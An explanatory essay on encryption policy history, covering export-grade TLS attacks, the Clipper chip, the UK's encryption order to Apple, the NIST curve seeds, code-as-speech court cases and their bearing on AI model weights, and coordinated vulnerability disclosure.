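The DROWN attack, announced in March 2016, could decrypt a connection even when both the connection and the victim's browser were fully modern. It relied on the server, or another server with the same private key, still answering requests in SSL version 2, which browsers had abandoned years before. An attacker recorded modern connections and sent altered pieces of them to the old service. The service replied using 40-bit keys, and by breaking those the attacker gradually learned the secret behind one of the recorded connections. In *DROWN*, Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues (2016) needed about 1,000 recorded connections to decrypt one. The computation took less than eight hours and cost $440 on rented computers.

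The researchers scanned the internet to find out how many servers were exposed. They expressed the results as shares of different totals:

| | All encrypted web servers | Servers with certificates that browsers trust | Encrypted sites among the million most popular domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK, March 2015 | 26.3% | 36.7% | 9.6% |
| Logjam, spring 2015 | not given | 3.4% or 4.9% | 8.4% |
| DROWN, March 2016 | 33% | 22% | 25% |

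The last column covers fewer than a million sites, because many popular sites did not yet offer encryption. In the Logjam scan 539,000 did, so 8.4% means about 45,000 sites. The middle column counts machines, so a hosting company with thousands of servers is counted thousands of times. According to Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015), a page that tracked the repairs, the share of trusted servers at risk from FREAK fell from 36.7% to 6.5%, while the share of popular sites at risk fell only from 9.6% to 8.5%. Counting machines probably explains the difference. Adrian's figures show that the larger drop took just a week, apparently because a few companies with very large numbers of machines fixed them all at once.

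Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) give two figures for the share of trusted web servers exposed to Logjam. The higher figure, 4.9%, comes from a scan in March 2015. The lower, 3.4%, may come from a later scan, since many operators were turning off export options that spring. The share was larger among servers that pass encrypted email to one another, at 14.8%.

The DROWN figures are high because, although only 17% of web servers supported SSL version 2, many others used the same key as a machine that did. Repairs were also slow, and 28% of all servers were still vulnerable more than three weeks after the announcement.

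These are shares of servers that an attacker could have exploited, and nobody knows how many connections attackers broke. The researchers had no reason to believe that anyone had used DROWN before they announced it. The export rules were also not the only cause. Browser makers wrote the buggy code, the designers of TLS left the choice of cipher out of the signature, and operators kept the old options switched on for 15 years after they had lost their purpose. Still, Adrian is right that FREAK would not have existed without the rules. After the government changed its regulations, it had no way to remove the weak ciphers from software already in use around the world.

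### The Clipper chip

A short key exposes its user to anyone with enough computing power, whereas key escrow was supposed to expose the user only to the government. Matt Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tells the story in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls with DES. The government worried that criminals would use it to avoid wiretaps, so the NSA hurriedly drew up an alternative and officials persuaded AT&T to adopt it. AT&T recalled the original model, and in return the government promised to buy many of the new ones, which sold for more than $1,000 each.

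The new device contained the Clipper chip, which the government announced in April 1993. Its cipher, Skipjack, was a secret NSA design with an 80-bit key, so trying every key would take about 17 million (2²⁴) times as long as with DES. Companies could also export Clipper products freely, unlike products with other strong encryption.

Every chip had a serial number and its own permanent key, called the unit key. The government split each unit key into two shares and stored each with a different federal agency. To rebuild the key, officials compared the two shares bit by bit and wrote 0 where they matched and 1 where they differed. For example, shares beginning 0110 and 1101 gave a key beginning 1011. A dishonest employee at one agency could not work out any part of the key from that agency's share alone.

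For each call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary session key. The chip encrypted a copy of the session key with its unit key, added its serial number, and encrypted the whole block with another key that all the chips shared. It sent this short block before the conversation began. A police force with a wiretap could open the block, read the serial number and take it to the two agencies. With both shares it could rebuild the unit key, recover the session key and decrypt the call.

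The split protected people against one corrupt agency, but not against a government whose agencies worked together. It also did little to limit a search once the police had the unit key, because that key would decrypt every other call from the same telephone, including recorded ones.

Critics asked why criminals would choose encryption that the government had promised to break, and how the agencies would protect their database of keys. They also distrusted a cipher that outsiders could not examine, and wondered why companies would pay for special chips when ordinary software was becoming fast enough to do the encryption. In 1994 Blaze found a design flaw that let users keep the strong encryption while blocking the government's access. The NSA had given him the hardware he tested and had agreed that he could publish his findings.

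The flaw was embarrassing, but Clipper would probably have failed without it. Only AT&T ever made a full product with the system, and few people wanted to buy it. The government had more success with the telephone network, because a 1994 law let it require telephone companies to build wiretapping into their equipment. For encryption, it relied on incentives instead, such as the export privileges it later gave for "key recovery". Diffie and Landau note that the government had switched to this term because "key escrow" had acquired a bad reputation.

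### The argument over access

Clipper's failure does not settle whether the police should have access to encrypted messages. A British government spokesperson told Martin (2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*) that a judge can authorise a search of a suspect's home, car or post, and that the government sees no reason to treat the online world differently. A company that encrypts everything by default and holds no keys puts the evidence out of reach, however serious the crime or good the grounds for a warrant. The government argues that elected politicians and judges, not technology companies, should make this choice.

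In 2018, technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, rejected the usual objection to government access, that criminals would simply switch to something else once they knew about it. The history of export controls gives the officials some support, since most people in the 1990s used whatever encryption came with their software. Many criminals are careless enough to keep using a service with government access, though a careful terrorist could avoid it. Some companies already hold their customers' keys and can hand over data without building anything new.

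The best-known reply is *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by 15 cryptographers and security researchers, including Blaze, Diffie and Landau. They argued that modern messaging systems delete each key soon after using it, so someone who steals a computer's keys today cannot read last year's messages. A system with guaranteed access would have to keep those keys or copies of the messages. They also argued that providing access makes software more complicated, which leads to more flaws, and that a store of keys would attract the world's best-equipped thieves. They pointed to Greece, where in 2004 and 2005 intruders used wiretapping features built into a mobile network to listen to about a hundred people, including the prime minister.

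They also asked which governments would get access. A company may have customers, staff and servers in both Britain and China, and if Britain can order it to decrypt messages, so can China. Independent courts can limit police access by requiring warrants, but that does not help someone whose messages fall under another country's laws.

This is a strong case against making every messaging service redesign itself. It is weaker for a company that already stores its customers' keys, for instance to help people who forget their passwords, because that company has already accepted much of the risk. But a government that orders such a company to keep the keys also stops it from later removing the risk with a safer design.

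### Britain's order to Apple

Advanced Data Protection makes iCloud, Apple's online storage service, safer by keeping the keys to a customer's data on the customer's own devices, so Apple cannot read the data even under a court order. The British government responded with a technical capability notice, a secret order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that can require a company to change its service so that the authorities can use their surveillance powers. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain in February 2025.

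Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), three judges of the tribunal that hears such cases, describe what happened next. Apple challenged the government in early 2025, and the government tried to keep even the existence of the case secret. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" to Americans' data. But in October the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. The new order covered only British users, according to Constantin (2026) in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

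Throughout this time the government would neither confirm nor deny that it had given Apple a notice, arguing that an answer would damage national security. On 19 November 2026 the judges rejected the argument and confirmed the notice themselves, finding that this would give Britain's adversaries no information they could not get elsewhere. The security researcher Bruce Schneier wrote "We all kind of knew this" in *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order* (2026). The judges have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and expect to hear that question in the first half of 2027, along with a separate challenge from Privacy International, Liberty and other claimants. Privacy International calls the powers dangerous and disproportionate in *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*.

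The government says that the notice only requires Apple to keep helping the police as it has for years. The police do keep the access they had, but customers in Britain cannot use a protection against hackers that Apple offers in other countries. The order leaves them, much like foreign Netscape users in the 1990s, with weaker security because of where they live. Adrian thinks the export-grade attacks prove that nobody can assign encryption by nationality, because internet traffic constantly crosses borders. Stored data is probably easier to divide by country, since a company can usually tell which country an account belongs to.

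### The NSA's unexplained numbers

The 1990s also left many cryptographers suspicious, with good reason, of anything the NSA had helped to design. Cook (2026) recalls in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the agency put a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating the random numbers that computers use as keys. Someone who knew the secret behind its constants could predict its output.

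A much more widely used standard raised the same suspicion. In 2000 NIST, the US government's standards institute, published a set of elliptic curves, which are equations that computers use for digital signatures and for agreeing on keys. The people who generated the curves put arbitrary numbers, called seeds, through a hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that nobody can easily reverse. They used each result to set part of an equation. This stopped them from choosing a weak curve directly, but if they knew of a weakness that nobody else did, they could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve. The NSA supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from.

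The best available story came from Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee. He remembered hashing a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" but had forgotten the exact words. Amateur investigators tried to guess the phrase, and in 2023 Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, announced a bounty for finding it.

Solinas had misremembered. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) announced that one of the company's AI models had solved the puzzle. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator included with many computer systems. Whoever made them had set the generator's starting value from the computer's clock and tried successive outputs until one gave a valid curve. Valsorda wrote his own version of the program and got the same seeds, as he reports in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). The seed for P-256, one of the best-known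 curves, came from a run that started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

The clock left the NSA little room to cheat. In 2017 the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described how the NSA might have reached a hypothetical class of weak curves if it had 2⁷⁰ seeds to choose from. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2²⁶. Even if the NSA could have picked any of those seconds and any of the first 16 suitable curves from each, it would have had only about 2³⁰ choices, about a trillionth of the number their method needed. Valsorda concludes that this rules out their method and any deliberate backdoor.

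The program produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and neither Valsorda nor Anthropic's researchers found a good explanation for the missing ones. Valsorda's estimate of 2³⁰ allows generously for this discrepancy.

Most specialists had trusted the curves anyway, partly because decades of study had turned up no weakness. Valsorda thinks that the speculation still damaged public confidence in sound encryption, and that a short note from the NSA in 1997 could have prevented much of it. He now recommends the NIST curves over their main rival, which Bernstein designed, although quantum-resistant signatures are about to replace them.

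## Publishing code and the courts

Export licences, short keys and escrow all restricted products. In the late 1970s the US government also tried to restrict research, because academics had begun to publish serious cryptography. According to Diffie and Landau, it wanted the kind of legal power that the Department of Energy claimed over atomic energy, where some information is "born classified", meaning secret from the moment it exists.

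### Secrecy orders and voluntary review

A 1951 law lets the Patent Office order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency asks. In 1978 the office sent such orders to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed a cipher device, and to a group in Seattle that had designed a voice scrambler. The inventors protested publicly, and the government withdrew both orders within months. Secrecy orders were a poor way to control research because they applied only to patent applicants.

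The NSA wanted a committee of the American Council on Education, an association of universities, to recommend legal limits on cryptographic research and publication. The committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA, which would give its opinion on any danger to national security.

An author could ignore the NSA's opinion of a paper, but an employer with government contracts had reason to listen. In 1989 Xerox sent the NSA a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. But voluntary review could delay a paper only while everyone who had a copy cooperated, and a reviewer had passed one to John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who put it on the internet. Merkle published the ciphers himself the following year.

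Diffie and Landau think the government soon realised that even if it could not control research on cryptography, it could still control its use through export rules. The internet then blurred the distinction between research and use. When a researcher put a program online, foreigners could download it, so officials treated the posting as an export.

### PGP on disk and in print

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer new to cryptography, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. It used keys far longer than the export rules allowed and soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for more than a year whether anyone had broken the law.

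While Zimmermann was under investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. It used a typeface that a scanner could read easily, so a buyer abroad could turn the pages back into a working program. The government did not try to stop the book. In January 1996 prosecutors dropped the investigation without explaining why.

Diffie and Landau suspect that the book influenced the decision not to prosecute Zimmermann. That is plausible, since prosecutors would have had to explain to a jury why he was a criminal when a university press could sell the same code to foreigners. But they may also have doubted that they could prove he had sent the program abroad, because other people had helped to put it online.

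Philip Karn, an engineer, set out to test the distinction between paper and disk. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that includes the source code of several ciphers. The department said he did not. A week later he asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and officials told him the disk was a "defense article". He appealed twice within the department, lost both times and sued in September 1995.

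Karn lost again in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). Judge Charles Richey assumed that the code was speech protected by the First Amendment but upheld the control anyway. He applied the test that the Supreme Court had used to uphold a man's punishment for burning his draft card. Under this test, a rule that restricts speech only as a side effect is valid if it serves an important government interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more speech than necessary. Richey found that the government objected to what the disk could do, not to any opinion on it.

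Karn argued that the restriction was pointless because foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey refused to consider this argument. The president had decided that the spread of cryptographic products would harm the country, and Richey thought judges should not second-guess such foreign policy decisions.

Karn had conceded that it took more time and effort to encrypt something with the printed code than with the disk, and for Richey this was enough to make the distinction between the two formats rational. The distinction was still a very weak way to slow the spread of a cipher, because only one person abroad had to type or scan the pages and everyone else could copy the result. Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal judge in California, disagreed with Richey in 1997, writing that the exception for print "makes little or no sense and is untenable", according to the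 First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States*.

The government seems to have known that the exception for printed code was fragile, because it reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan. It had a good reason not to use that right, since a ban on books would have been much harder to defend in court than a ban on disks.

### Bernstein and Snuffle

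Patel's case concerned Daniel Bernstein, the cryptographer who later examined the NIST curves. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he noticed that the export rules covered ciphers but not hash functions. He thought this absurd, because anyone could build a cipher out of a hash function, and he wrote a program called Snuffle to prove it. The source code filled less than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything by itself, because users had to supply the hash function.

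Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish his encryption code, an academic paper about it and a set of instructions in English. The department told him he needed a licence for all three. He sued in February 1995, and a few months later officials said they had not meant to restrict the paper. Judge Patel ruled in his favour three times in 1996 and 1997. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. On 6 May 1999, a three-judge panel upheld her judgment by two votes to one (*Bernstein v. USDOJ*, 1999).

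The central issue in the case was prior restraint, a government bar on speech before publication. American courts distrust prior restraints more than punishment afterwards, partly because people who need an official's permission to speak tend to censor themselves. The panel saw signs of this among cryptographers, and quoted the National Research Council's finding that companies kept quiet about their complaints because they depended on the officials who handled export licences.

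Bernstein wanted to challenge the licensing rule as a whole without first applying for a licence. To do this, he had to show that the rule gave officials wide power to suppress speech and that it was closely connected with expression. The first was easy to show, because officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and they had no more specific guidance.

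It was harder to show that source code was expression. Judge Betty Fletcher, who wrote for the majority, relied on evidence from cryptographers and computer scientists about how they used it. Harold Abelson, a professor at MIT, gave the example of square roots. The definition of a square root does not show how to find one, but there is an ancient method for doing so: guess the root, divide the number by the guess, average the result with the guess, and repeat using the average as the new guess. For the square root of 10, a first guess of 3 leads to 3.167, close to the true value of 3.162. A programming language lets people write down such methods exactly. Fletcher concluded that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations.

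The government did not really dispute this. It argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can make a computer do something without conveying anything to its user. The NSA wanted to control software "solely on the basis of what it does". Fletcher answered that a computer cannot run source code until another program, a compiler, has translated it into object code, and that programmers write source code partly for other people to read. More importantly, she did not accept that speech loses its protection because it also does something. She argued that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not let the government license what people say aloud.

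The majority decided that the rule restrained speech, so it looked for the safeguards the Supreme Court requires of such licensing schemes, including a short deadline and prompt review by a court. The rules gave officials 90 days, but officials could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline. An unsuccessful applicant could appeal only within the government, not to a court. The majority therefore found the rule unconstitutional. It did not have to decide whether an immediate threat to national security could justify a prior restraint, because the government had not claimed that Snuffle posed one.

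Fletcher stressed that the holding was narrow. She wrote that much software expresses nothing, and the panel took no position on object code because it had no evidence about how cryptographers used it to communicate. The practical effect was much wider, because source code was so entangled with other products that the judges would have had to rewrite the regulations line by line to save the rest, and they refused. The Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999) highlighted this part of the ruling when the government asked the court to reconsider.

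Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He agreed that Bernstein used his code to discuss ideas, but thought most people who obtain encryption source code want only to encrypt their messages, and that few could understand it. He saw the code as a part for building a machine, and exporting it as conduct rather than speech. He would have let Bernstein argue that the government could not apply the rule to him, but not that the rule was invalid for everyone. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher but saw merit in Nelson's view, and suggested that the Supreme Court might want to take the case.

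Nelson was probably right about how most people used encryption code. But his approach would have left each researcher to fight a separate case, and Bernstein's had already taken four years.

### The rehearing that never took place

The full Ninth Circuit never decided who was right. On 30 September 1999, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), it granted a rehearing before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. Two weeks earlier, the government had announced the liberalisation that took effect in January 2000. In April 2000, before any rehearing, the court sent the case back to Patel to consider the new rules.

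Those rules let Bernstein put his source code online without a licence, as long as he told the government by email where it was or sent a copy. He continued the lawsuit, arguing that even this requirement was too much. The Department of Justice complained in *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2002) that he kept citing an appeals ruling "that no longer exists". At a hearing that October, a government lawyer promised that researchers working together at conferences would not have to send an email every time they changed an algorithm. Patel dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. She said he could return if he faced "a concrete threat of enforcement", as quoted by Bernstein in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003).

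In *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly*, McCullagh (2003) reports that Bernstein's lawyers accused the government of repeatedly changing the rules to derail the case. The timing gives them some support. Rule changes also affected Karn's case. An appeals court sent it back in January 1997 because the Commerce Department had just taken over encryption exports, and Karn let it lapse after the reform of 2000. "I got everything I wanted," he wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case*. But the government also had commercial and political reasons to relax the rules. The government points out that President Clinton announced the 1996 transfer three weeks before Patel first struck down the licensing scheme.

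### Junger and the law today

Of the three cases, only Peter Junger's produced an appeals ruling that still stands. Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him he needed a licence to export four of his five programs. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code without a licence, but he needed one for an electronic copy if it included any of the controlled software.

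The trial judge ruled against Junger because encryption code was "inherently functional". The Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley* in April 2000. The judges noted that most people cannot read source code or musical scores, but programmers use source code to communicate, as musicians use scores. They held that the First Amendment protects source code.

Junger had not won the right to publish, however. The Sixth Circuit said that courts should consider what code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it, and that national security can outweigh free speech. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would directly reduce it. The judges thought the evidence did not settle this, and sent the case back for the trial judge to examine the new rules.

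The Congressional Research Service (2001) said the results of these cases generally depended on whether a court saw encryption as expressive or functional. That fits Bernstein's case and Junger's defeat at trial, but not Karn's case, where the judge assumed the code was speech and still upheld the export control. A court also has to decide how closely to examine the government's reasons.

| Decision | Ruling | Status today |
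|---|---|---|
| Karn, trial court, 1996 | The government can control the disk even if the code is speech | Binds no other court |
| Bernstein, trial court, 1996–97 | Source code is speech, and the licensing rules are unconstitutional | Binds no other court |
| Bernstein, appeals panel, 1999 | The same result, on narrower grounds | Not precedent, because the court withdrew it |
| Junger, appeals court, 2000 | Source code is protected speech, but the rules may still be valid | Binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee |

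Junger's appeal is the leading case on encryption as a matter of precedent, although people often cite Bernstein's victory as if it had settled the law. The First Amendment Encyclopedia calls Patel's 1997 ruling the leading case, while Junger thought his own appeal was, in a comment reprinted in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*. Judges may adopt the reasoning of the withdrawn opinion in Bernstein's case if it convinces them, but none has to follow it.

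In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York also treated code as speech, but it upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the order targeted what the program did. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the government can require a licence to publish encryption code.

### Model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Developers of open-weight models publish these numbers for anyone to download. In *AI Export Controls*, a law student's article, Cremean (2025) found that American controls on AI software were still narrow and covered only some closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. Developers of open-weight models therefore faced no licensing rule like the one Bernstein fought.

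People who publish model weights could borrow some of Bernstein's arguments if they faced a similar restriction. Judge Fletcher valued source code partly because other cryptographers could compile it and test the cipher. Researchers similarly publish weights so that others can check their results and study how the model works. If speech stays protected when it also performs a function, the fact that weights run on a computer is not enough to deny them protection.

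But Fletcher's main reason for protecting source code was that people write it for other people to read. Nobody writes a model's weights one by one or learns much by reading them. In that respect, weights are more like object code, on which her panel took no position because it lacked evidence. Such evidence might be easier to provide for weights, since some researchers examine them for a living, though they need software to do it.

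A file that people cannot read can still contain speech. Nobody can read the raw data of a music recording, but it is protected because a machine can turn it back into the musician's performance. The comparison is weaker for a language model, because a recording reproduces what a musician chose to play, while a model produces new text that its developers have never seen.

Fromer (2001), in *Sixth Circuit Classifies Computer Source Code as Protected Speech*, thought the Sixth Circuit had gone too far by protecting all source code. She proposed a stricter test that asks whether the publisher meant to convey a particular message and whether the audience was likely to understand it, as the Supreme Court did in a case about a flag with a peace symbol attached. Junger's code would pass because he wrote it to teach students, but code that a browser downloads and runs without anyone looking at it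 would not.

Under this test, a university group that releases a small model to demonstrate a training method might have a case, but a company that releases a model for millions of people to run probably would not. A weakness of the test is that the Supreme Court has said the First Amendment plainly protects Jackson Pollock's paintings, even though it would be hard to say what particular message they convey.

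Weights also differ from ciphers in a way that helps the government. A short cipher program gives its reader both the idea and, once compiled, the tool. The developers of a large AI model can publish a paper and training code that explain the method, but readers still need a great deal of data and computing power to produce the weights. A government could therefore restrict the weights while leaving the research free. Fletcher drew a similar line when she wrote that efforts to stop scientific ideas were much more suspect than efforts to stop encryption products.

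MIT Press got round the export ban on PGP by printing its source code in a book, but a publisher could not get round a ban on model weights the same way. At a thousand numbers to the page, a fairly small model with seven billion weights would fill seven million pages.

Even if judges decided that weights were speech, the government could defend a restriction. Under the Sixth Circuit's approach, it would have to show that the rule would do some good, which would be difficult if foreigners could download an equally capable model from another country. Cremean thinks that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, which would help a challenger. But she also expects courts to defer to the agencies that control exports, as Richey did when he refused to consider that Karn's code was already available abroad.

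The free-speech claim for model weights is weaker than the one for source code, but it could still succeed. The government would have the most trouble defending a rule like the one Bernstein challenged, which let officials refuse permission for vague reasons, with no deadline and no judicial review. A rule with precise criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal to a court would be easier to defend, whether or not judges treat weights as speech.

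### Models offered as a service

Many companies keep their models' weights secret and let customers use the models over the internet. Customers send questions and receive answers, but never get a copy of the software. If the government barred such a company from serving certain customers, the company could not argue, as Bernstein did, that it was losing the right to publish its software, because it had never intended to publish it.

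The company would have to base its argument on the model's answers instead. It might claim that they are its own speech, since it trained the model to write in a particular way, and its customers might claim a right to receive them. American judges have only begun to consider such claims. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over the death of a teenager who had used Character.AI's chatbots, said she was not prepared at that early stage to hold that the chatbots' output was speech.

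Customers outside the United States would probably have the weakest claim, because Fletcher based her decision on Bernstein's right to speak and expressly not on foreigners' right to hear him. American customers could argue more strongly from her remark about spoken commands, because a question typed to a chatbot is ordinary English that also operates a computer. A rule that punished people for asking certain questions would clearly restrict speech, but a court might see a rule that only barred them from a particular model as a limit on access to a machine, since they could still write the same words elsewhere.

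## How coordinated vulnerability disclosure works

Most professional researchers now practise coordinated disclosure. When they find a vulnerability, they tell the software's maker privately, give it time to write a patch, and publish once the patch is out or a deadline has passed. Until then, everyone who knows of the flaw keeps it secret, which is called an embargo. The practice grew out of decades of arguments between researchers, software companies and the people who run computer networks, and owes little to courts or export officials. Governments have only recently begun to add laws.

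### One flaw in Windows

In autumn 2014 James Forshaw found a flaw in the part of Windows 8.1 that loads a user's settings at login. It let someone with an ordinary account gain powers that only the system should have. Forshaw worked for Project Zero, a team that Google had announced that July to look for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' software. At this point only his team knew of the flaw, unless someone else had found it and kept quiet.

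He reported it to Microsoft on 13 October. According to Google Project Zero (2019), such a report contained a detailed technical description and a warning that it would become public after 90 days. The team keeps each report in an online tracker, where at first only its members can read the technical content.

The maker then acknowledges the report, which shows only that someone has received it, and tries to reproduce the flaw. Its engineers run the finder's demonstration on their own machines and work out which versions of the product are affected. The maker now shares the secret with the programmers who write the patch and the testers who check that it breaks nothing else.

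On 11 November Microsoft told Google that it planned to release the patch in February 2015, and asked whether this would be a problem. Google replied that the deadline was 11 January and that it gave every vendor the same 90 days. A month later Microsoft said it could release the patch in January after all. It releases most patches on the second Tuesday of the month, which that January was the 13th, so it asked Google to wait two more days, but Google refused.

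On Sunday 11 January Google made the tracker entry public, including the demonstration code. This gave attackers instructions for exploiting the flaw two days before Microsoft released the patch. The patch came with an advisory, a public notice that tells customers which products have the flaw and how to protect them.

The patch and advisory usually come out first. The advisory carries a CVE number, an identifier from a shared catalogue that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. It seldom explains how to attack the flaw. The finder publishes the technical details later, when customers have had some time to install the patch. Attackers may work out the details sooner by comparing the old and new versions of the program to see what the patch changed.

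Chris Betz, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, complained that Google's decision felt like a "gotcha" and that customers might suffer. Google softened the rule a month later (MacRumors, *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy*, 2015). Software makers that gave a release date for their patch could get up to 14 extra days, and deadlines no longer expired on weekends or public holidays. The extra days would have prevented both days of exposure for Microsoft's customers, while the weekend rule alone would have prevented one.

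If a maker does nothing, Project Zero publishes the flaw at the deadline. If the maker says it will not fix the flaw, the team publishes straight away, reasoning that a bug the maker does not consider a security problem needs no secrecy.

A finder who gets no answer from the maker can also turn to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a government-funded group at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff try to verify the report, decide whether to take the case and then contact the maker. They plan to publish 45 days after first trying to contact the maker, and usually show the finder and the maker a draft one or two weeks before publication.

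### The Morris worm and Bugtraq

CERT/CC exists because of the Morris worm, which Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released on 2 November 1988. The worm copied itself between computers through flaws in Unix software and disrupted perhaps 6,000 of them, about a tenth of the internet at the time. The people trying to stop it had no agreed way to find one another or share what they learned. Within weeks, the Pentagon's research agency set up CERT/CC to coordinate the response to such emergencies.

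In its early years, CERT/CC passed vulnerability reports to vendors and generally published an advisory only when a patch existed. Network administrators complained that this took too long and that the advisories told them too little to judge their own risk. In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where people posted vulnerabilities in detail, often with working exploits. Its subscribers favoured full disclosure, which means publishing all the details immediately.

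CERT/CC partly gave way to its critics in 2000. In *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Hernan (2000) announced on Bugtraq that from 9 October CERT/CC would publish reports after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed. Some still thought this was too slow. "The bad guys don't need 45 days," Alan Paller of SANS, a security-training organisation, told Government Technology, although he conceded that CERT/CC could hardly satisfy both camps. Elias Levy, who ran Bugtraq, attributed the change to younger staff who had grown up with full disclosure.

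### Microsoft and "responsible" disclosure

Microsoft wanted researchers to publish less detail about security flaws. Scott Culp, who managed its security response centre, made the case in an October 2001 essay called *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*. The worms Code Red and Nimda had just infected hundreds of thousands of computers, and Culp argued that researchers who published exploits had shown the worms' creators how to build them. He did not object to researchers finding flaws or telling people that they existed. But he wrote that administrators did not need to know how an attack worked to install a patch, just as people with headaches did not need to know how to cause one to take an aspirin.

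Schneier, the textbook author whose code Karn had tried to export, defended full disclosure in his newsletter the next month. He argued that when researchers reported flaws privately, companies ignored the reports, denied the flaws or threatened the researchers, and that companies began to fix flaws promptly only when publication embarrassed them. He also argued that secrecy left customers unable to judge their own risk, while attackers might already know of the flaw. He still favoured giving companies some notice before publication.

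The worms of 2001 do not settle the argument. Microsoft had released patches for the main flaws before the worms appeared, so much of the damage occurred because owners had not installed them. Culp could reply that this made published exploits more dangerous, since many computers would always be out of date.

A paper published by SANS described disclosure in those years as ranging "from a loosely organized effort to utter chaos" and noted a new term, "responsible disclosure". In 2002 Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal proposed a responsible disclosure process to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, but withdrew it when members objected that the subject was outside the group's remit. Many researchers disliked the word "responsible" because it implied that anyone who published a vulnerability without the maker's permission was irresponsible, however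 long the maker had delayed.

The dispute resumed in June 2010, when Tavis Ormandy, a Google engineer, published a flaw in Windows five days after reporting it. He said Microsoft would not commit to fixing it within 60 days. In July Google's security staff criticised the term "responsible disclosure" and proposed 60 days as a reasonable limit for serious flaws. Microsoft announced the same month that it would say "coordinated" instead of "responsible". The new term was less insulting, but Microsoft still opposed fixed deadlines, as it did in Forshaw's case four years later.

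Two international standards now describe the maker's role. ISO/IEC 29147, from 2014, covers how to receive reports and publish advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111, from 2013, covers how to investigate and fix flaws internally. Neither sets a fixed number of days before publication, which was the two sides' main disagreement.

### Why the deadline matters

A private report of a flaw gives the product's maker little reason to hurry. A patch takes up engineers' time now, while the harm from leaving the flaw alone falls on customers and may never be discovered. Google Project Zero says that Google's researchers let makers decide the timing for over a decade, and that many fixes took more than six months and some flaws were never fixed.

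Under a disclosure deadline, the finder promises to keep the flaw private until a set date, and the maker knows that its customers will learn of it then, patched or not. In SC Media's *Responsible vulnerability disclosure in 2025* (2025), security executive Martin Jartelius describes full disclosure as the fallback that makes private reporting effective. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives another reason for setting a date. In CERT/CC's experience, finders who see no reliable route to publication often feel forced to publish on their own.

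The threat to publish works only if makers believe it, which is the best defence of Google's refusal to wait two days for Microsoft in January 2015. If it had waited, other makers would have had good reason to ask for a week. Project Zero counts only 10 extensions in 2,103 cases, apart from grace periods. It has seldom had to publish a flaw that had no patch. Of 1,927 reports between February 2015 and July 2025, makers fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period, leaving 60 unfixed by then.

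Even a few unpatched flaws could do harm, but Project Zero has long argued that publishing them helps attackers very little. Most of its reports cover only one of the several flaws that a real attack needs, and anyone skilled enough to supply the rest could probably replace that one. This argument is weaker now that AI models can do much of the skilled work. But the models also weaken the case for waiting, because they make an attacker more likely to find the flaw during the embargo. Google (2015) had already warned that sophisticated attackers often knew of a flaw in an important product before Google's researchers found it.

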